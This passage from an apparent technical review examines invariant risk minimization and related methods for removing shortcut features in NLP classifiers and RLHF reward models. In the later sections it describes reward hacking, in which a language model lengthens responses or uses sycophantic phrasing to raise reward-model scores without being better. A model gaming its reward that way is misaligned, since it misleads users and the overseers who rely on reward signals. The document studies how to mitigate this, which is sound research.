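When the marker was always wrong, IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy that ERM lost because of the markers. The loss was small because the sentences alone allow about 90% accuracy and the marker only 80%. This version had no added label noise, so following the marker when it conflicted with the sentence would have done little to reduce ERM's training error.

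For natural biases, Dranker and colleagues first trained a model on only the biased feature, such as the hypothesis without its premise. They labelled training examples "aligned" with the bias if this model confidently got them right and "misaligned" if it confidently got them wrong. They then sampled two environments, one with 70% of the biased examples aligned and the other with 90%. This procedure requires someone to name the bias in advance, which IRM is supposed to make unnecessary.

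They tested the hypothesis bias just described and a word-overlap bias, where sentence pairs that share many words tend to be labelled as entailment. The word-overlap scores are macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the classes.

| Bias | Method | Unbiased examples | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | ERM | 84.5% | 97.4% | 62.6 ± 1.2% |
| Hypothesis | IRM | 82.6% | 91.4% | 65.1 ± 2.3% |
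| Word overlap | ERM | 85.2% | 96.7% | 62.7 ± 2.0% |
| Word overlap | IRM | 83.8% | 95.4% | 64.1 ± 3.9% |

IRM gained 2.5 and 1.5 points on misaligned examples, which is small compared with the variation between random seeds. In the hypothesis-bias test, annotators also agreed with each other less on misaligned examples, so no model could be expected to score as highly on them as on aligned ones. This may also have made training harder, because the environment with more misaligned examples probably had noisier labels. Choe and colleagues found that IRMv1 fails on Colored MNIST when label noise differs too much between environments.

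The gains did not carry over to two separate test sets designed to expose shortcuts. IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other. IRM also lost its advantage when the bias was weak or appeared in few examples, or when there was little training data. Some runs fell to near-chance accuracy, but this could be detected from the training data alone.

All the experiments in the paper's main text use environments that the researchers constructed. Grunenwald and colleagues cite the paper as also reporting limited benefits when MultiNLI's natural genres served as environments. They also note that IRM showed no consistent advantage on the text tasks in the WILDS benchmark.

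### Language models trained across sources

*Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021) applies the game version of IRM to models that predict missing words. Each environment's classifier is an output layer on a shared network. The model still averages these layers' outputs, and each turn updates one output layer and the shared network.

In one experiment, two pretrained models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, were trained further on clean Wikipedia articles and on articles with their HTML code, then tested on clean articles. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the missing words better. For DistilBERT, it was 4.71 with ordinary training and 4.43 with invariant training. For RoBERTa, it was 3.93 and 3.66. A control that averaged several output layers but updated all of them on every batch reached 4.66 and 3.79. Updating the output layers in turn, as invariant training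 does, therefore accounts for most of the gain on DistilBERT and about half of it on RoBERTa.

In a second experiment, Peyrard and colleagues trained a model on one environment of ordinary text and another with the gendered words swapped, so "he" became "she". They then hid gendered words in the test text and measured how strongly the model's predictions favoured one gender. Ordinary training removed most of this bias only if the two environments were about the same size. Invariant training removed as much of it even when the swapped text was a tenth the size of the ordinary text.

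This may be due more to balancing than to invariance. Each environment gets the same number of turns regardless of its size, so the swapped text has as much influence as the original. In this task, that is enough to make the original gender correlation uninformative.

The results on natural sources are also hard to attribute to invariance. Peyrard and colleagues trained on 11 of the 20 sources in the Pile, a text collection, and tested on the other nine. For DistilBERT, invariant training lowered perplexity by 4% on the new sources but by 22% on the training sources. A method that works by discarding unstable features should do worse on the training sources, since those features are useful there. The control with averaged output layers also lowered perplexity on the training sources, by 14%, but did worse than ordinary training on the new ones. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks,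 the average score rose only from 72.12 to 72.45. Peyrard and colleagues take this as a sign that the Pile's sources are not the best environments for those tasks.

### Three ways to generate a shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRMv1's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They used DistilBERT to turn each text into 768 numbers, kept that network frozen, and trained only a linear classifier on top. Their three datasets were Amazon book reviews (helpful or unhelpful), AG News articles (four topics) and film descriptions (thriller or romance). They created the shortcut in three ways:

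- **Label-generated.** They inserted a word chosen according to the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words throughout the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They also flipped 20% of the training labels.
- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influenced the label, and the inserted word was a noisy reading of that variable. The reading was wrong 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
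- **Selection.** They inserted nothing, but chose examples so that an existing feature agreed with the label 70% or 90% of the time. The feature was the star rating for book reviews and the length of the text for the other two datasets.

At test, they reversed each shortcut completely. The table gives test accuracy for ERM and then IRM, averaged over three runs.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News | Films |
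|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher in all nine settings, but 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data. The classes were equally common in every environment. This matters most for the films, because their genre, which is the label, shapes the text.

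These gains are far larger than those Dranker and colleagues found with real sentences, probably in part because of label noise. In a separate sweep on the news data, with shortcuts generated from the labels, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3% when the labels were clean. With 25% of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM scored 80.5%. On the other two datasets, where the text predicts the label less well, IRM led even with clean labels.

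Freezing the network may also have helped. A linear classifier with a few hundred weights cannot memorise tens of thousands of examples, so it avoids the overfitting that makes the penalty vanish in large networks. Dranker and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned all of BERT.

The confounding results are less reliable than the others. With a confounded shortcut, ERM beat IRM in all 12 combinations of dataset and noise level in the sweep, despite the paper's claim that every version of IRM consistently outperformed ERM. ERM scored 78% to 88% on the news data in that sweep, compared with 24.4% in the main results, so the conditions must have differed in some important way.

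Grunenwald and colleagues also used the sweep to choose the penalty weight, judging each value by accuracy under the reversed shortcut, so the choice relied on test-environment validation. They report similar results for weights from 50 to 125, but this range is narrow, and they used a weight of 1,000 for their next task.

### Gender and actors' names

Ten classifiers each had to identify a person's profession from a short biography, choosing between a profession with mostly male biographies and one with mostly female biographies, such as physician and nurse. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the data so that gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. The test set contained only people of the minority gender in each profession.

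Mean accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, and IRM beat ERM on every pair. The gain averaged 43.9 points for the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 26.9 points for the five with the least similar. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing.

The link between gender and profession is real, but the researchers had to make the model more likely to rely on it. They flipped 25% of the training labels because words specific to each profession would otherwise have been too informative. In a single run with six professions, ERM scored 70.6% when the correlation was reversed, and only 25.6% of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue.

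The paper also used gender annotations to build the environments. One could use the same annotations to balance the groups or run Group DRO, but the paper doesn't compare IRM with either method. It therefore shows that IRM can remove a known bias from text features, but not that IRM makes better use of the annotations than simpler methods.

In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to 5% of the film reviews used for training. They usually put Morgan Freeman's name in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. This pairing held every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested the models on each review in its original form, with the matching name, and with the misleading name. The table shows how many points accuracy fell with the misleading name.

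| Method | Accuracy over all three forms | Cost, negative reviews | Cost, positive reviews | Average size of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.7 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.3 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 10.0 |

The paper's main measure is the average of the two drops in accuracy, with a gain counted as a negative drop. It falls from 18.6 points for ERM to 4.9 at λ = 100, the strongest penalty, but partly because a gain at that setting offsets a drop. Putting Freeman's name in negative reviews and Sandler's in positive ones both made the classifier more likely to answer "positive", so it was still responding to the names. If we ignore the signs, λ = 75 is better than λ = 100 on both accuracy and reliance on the names.

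The best penalty weight also depends on how common the cue is. When 25% of reviews contained an inserted name, λ = 50 raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and reduced the average drop from 29.1 to 11.5 points. When only 5% did, the same weight slightly reduced accuracy.

### Reward models and what IRM would require

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give each response a score r, so that the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A language model then learns to produce responses with high scores.

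If people preferred longer responses in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The language model can then raise its score by writing longer responses that are no better, which is a form of reward hacking. Colored MNIST has a fixed test distribution, whereas training the language model shifts its responses towards whatever the reward model overvalues.

To apply IRM, we would need comparisons from several sources in which the link between response length and preference varies. Suppose people chose the longer response 70% of the time in one source and 90% in another. A reward model that used only length would need a score difference of 0.85 to fit the first source and 2.20 to fit the second, so no single difference would be optimal for both. IRM would still have difficulty if the people in the two sources valued different things, because the preferences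 we want the model to learn would then vary too.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) applies the IRM penalty to a reward function, but outside language models. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour. Each expert's data form an environment, and the penalty discourages the learned reward from using features whose relation to behaviour differs between experts.

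### Making the reward independent of a named feature

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for a reward that would stay the same if a response's length, or some other named feature, changed and nothing else did. They call this counterfactual invariance. Since nobody can observe the same response at two lengths, they enforce a weaker condition that follows from it under their causal assumptions: the reward should be statistically independent of length. They sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual preference loss:

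$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})\right] + \lambda \sum_{m, m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between two distributions and is zero when they are the same.

This is closer to feature matching than to IRM, because the groups are values of the unwanted feature, whereas IRM's environments are sources in which that feature's relation to the label varies. The penalty therefore works on a single dataset, but someone has to specify the feature. The penalty can also remove useful information. If longer responses are better on average because they explain more, a reward that tracks quality will not be independent of length.

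Wang and colleagues also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. The difference matters on Colored MNIST, where a perfect digit reader answers "5–9" for 67.5% of red training images and 32.5% of green ones, so it violates the unconditional requirement that answers be independent of colour. Among images with label 1, it answers "5–9" for 75% of each colour, so it satisfies the conditional version.

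They tested the method on four biases: sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), length, irrelevant concepts and discrimination. For sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of comparisons and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They report that the method reduced all four biases. But the user in the sycophancy prompts always suggests the correct answer, so the experiment tests reliance on a phrase more than willingness to endorse mistakes.

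Later work also measures how reward varies with length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that its model's average reward for preferred answers to mathematical problems barely changed across length bins, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This is good evidence that the model does not reward length much in that setting, but a model that gave every answer the same score would have a standard deviation of zero, so this measure has to be read alongside accuracy.

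Other methods address length bias without imposing invariance across environments. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) separates the features behind a reward and assigns them to different expert models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to predict the reward from length alone, then uses the fitted relation to remove the bias from the reward model.

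### Equal returns across groups of prompts

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, leave the reward model unchanged and impose invariance on the language model it trains. They maximise the expected return (total reward) minus a penalty on how much it varies between groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta \, \mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2)$$

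R₁ and R₂ are the average returns in two groups. The critic, a network that estimates future reward, assigns responses to the groups to maximise the variance between R₁ and R₂. The language model then learns to reduce that variance. This is V-REx with inferred environments, not IRM. On examples that are harder to improve, the method also relaxes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

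They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the results with those of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a fixed version of the usual penalty. The table gives the percentages of comparisons won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Version | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
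| Without the relaxed penalty | 35.2 / 28.5 | 24.6 / 9.2 | 31.3 / 22.9 |
| Without the variance term | 31.1 / 30.1 | 23.4 / 19.5 | 29.3 / 24.4 |

Human judges gave similar results for the full method. It also still outperformed PPO on a different set of harmful prompts and on news articles. Removing the variance term hurt performance more than removing the relaxed penalty, so equalising returns seems to help.

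It is less clear that the method removes spurious features. The inferred groups separated examples by how quickly reward rose on them, which may not correspond to any misleading cue. If the reward model overvalued length equally in both groups, a language model could write longer responses in both and keep the returns equal. Win rates measure overall quality, so they cannot show whether the model came to rely less on any particular cue.
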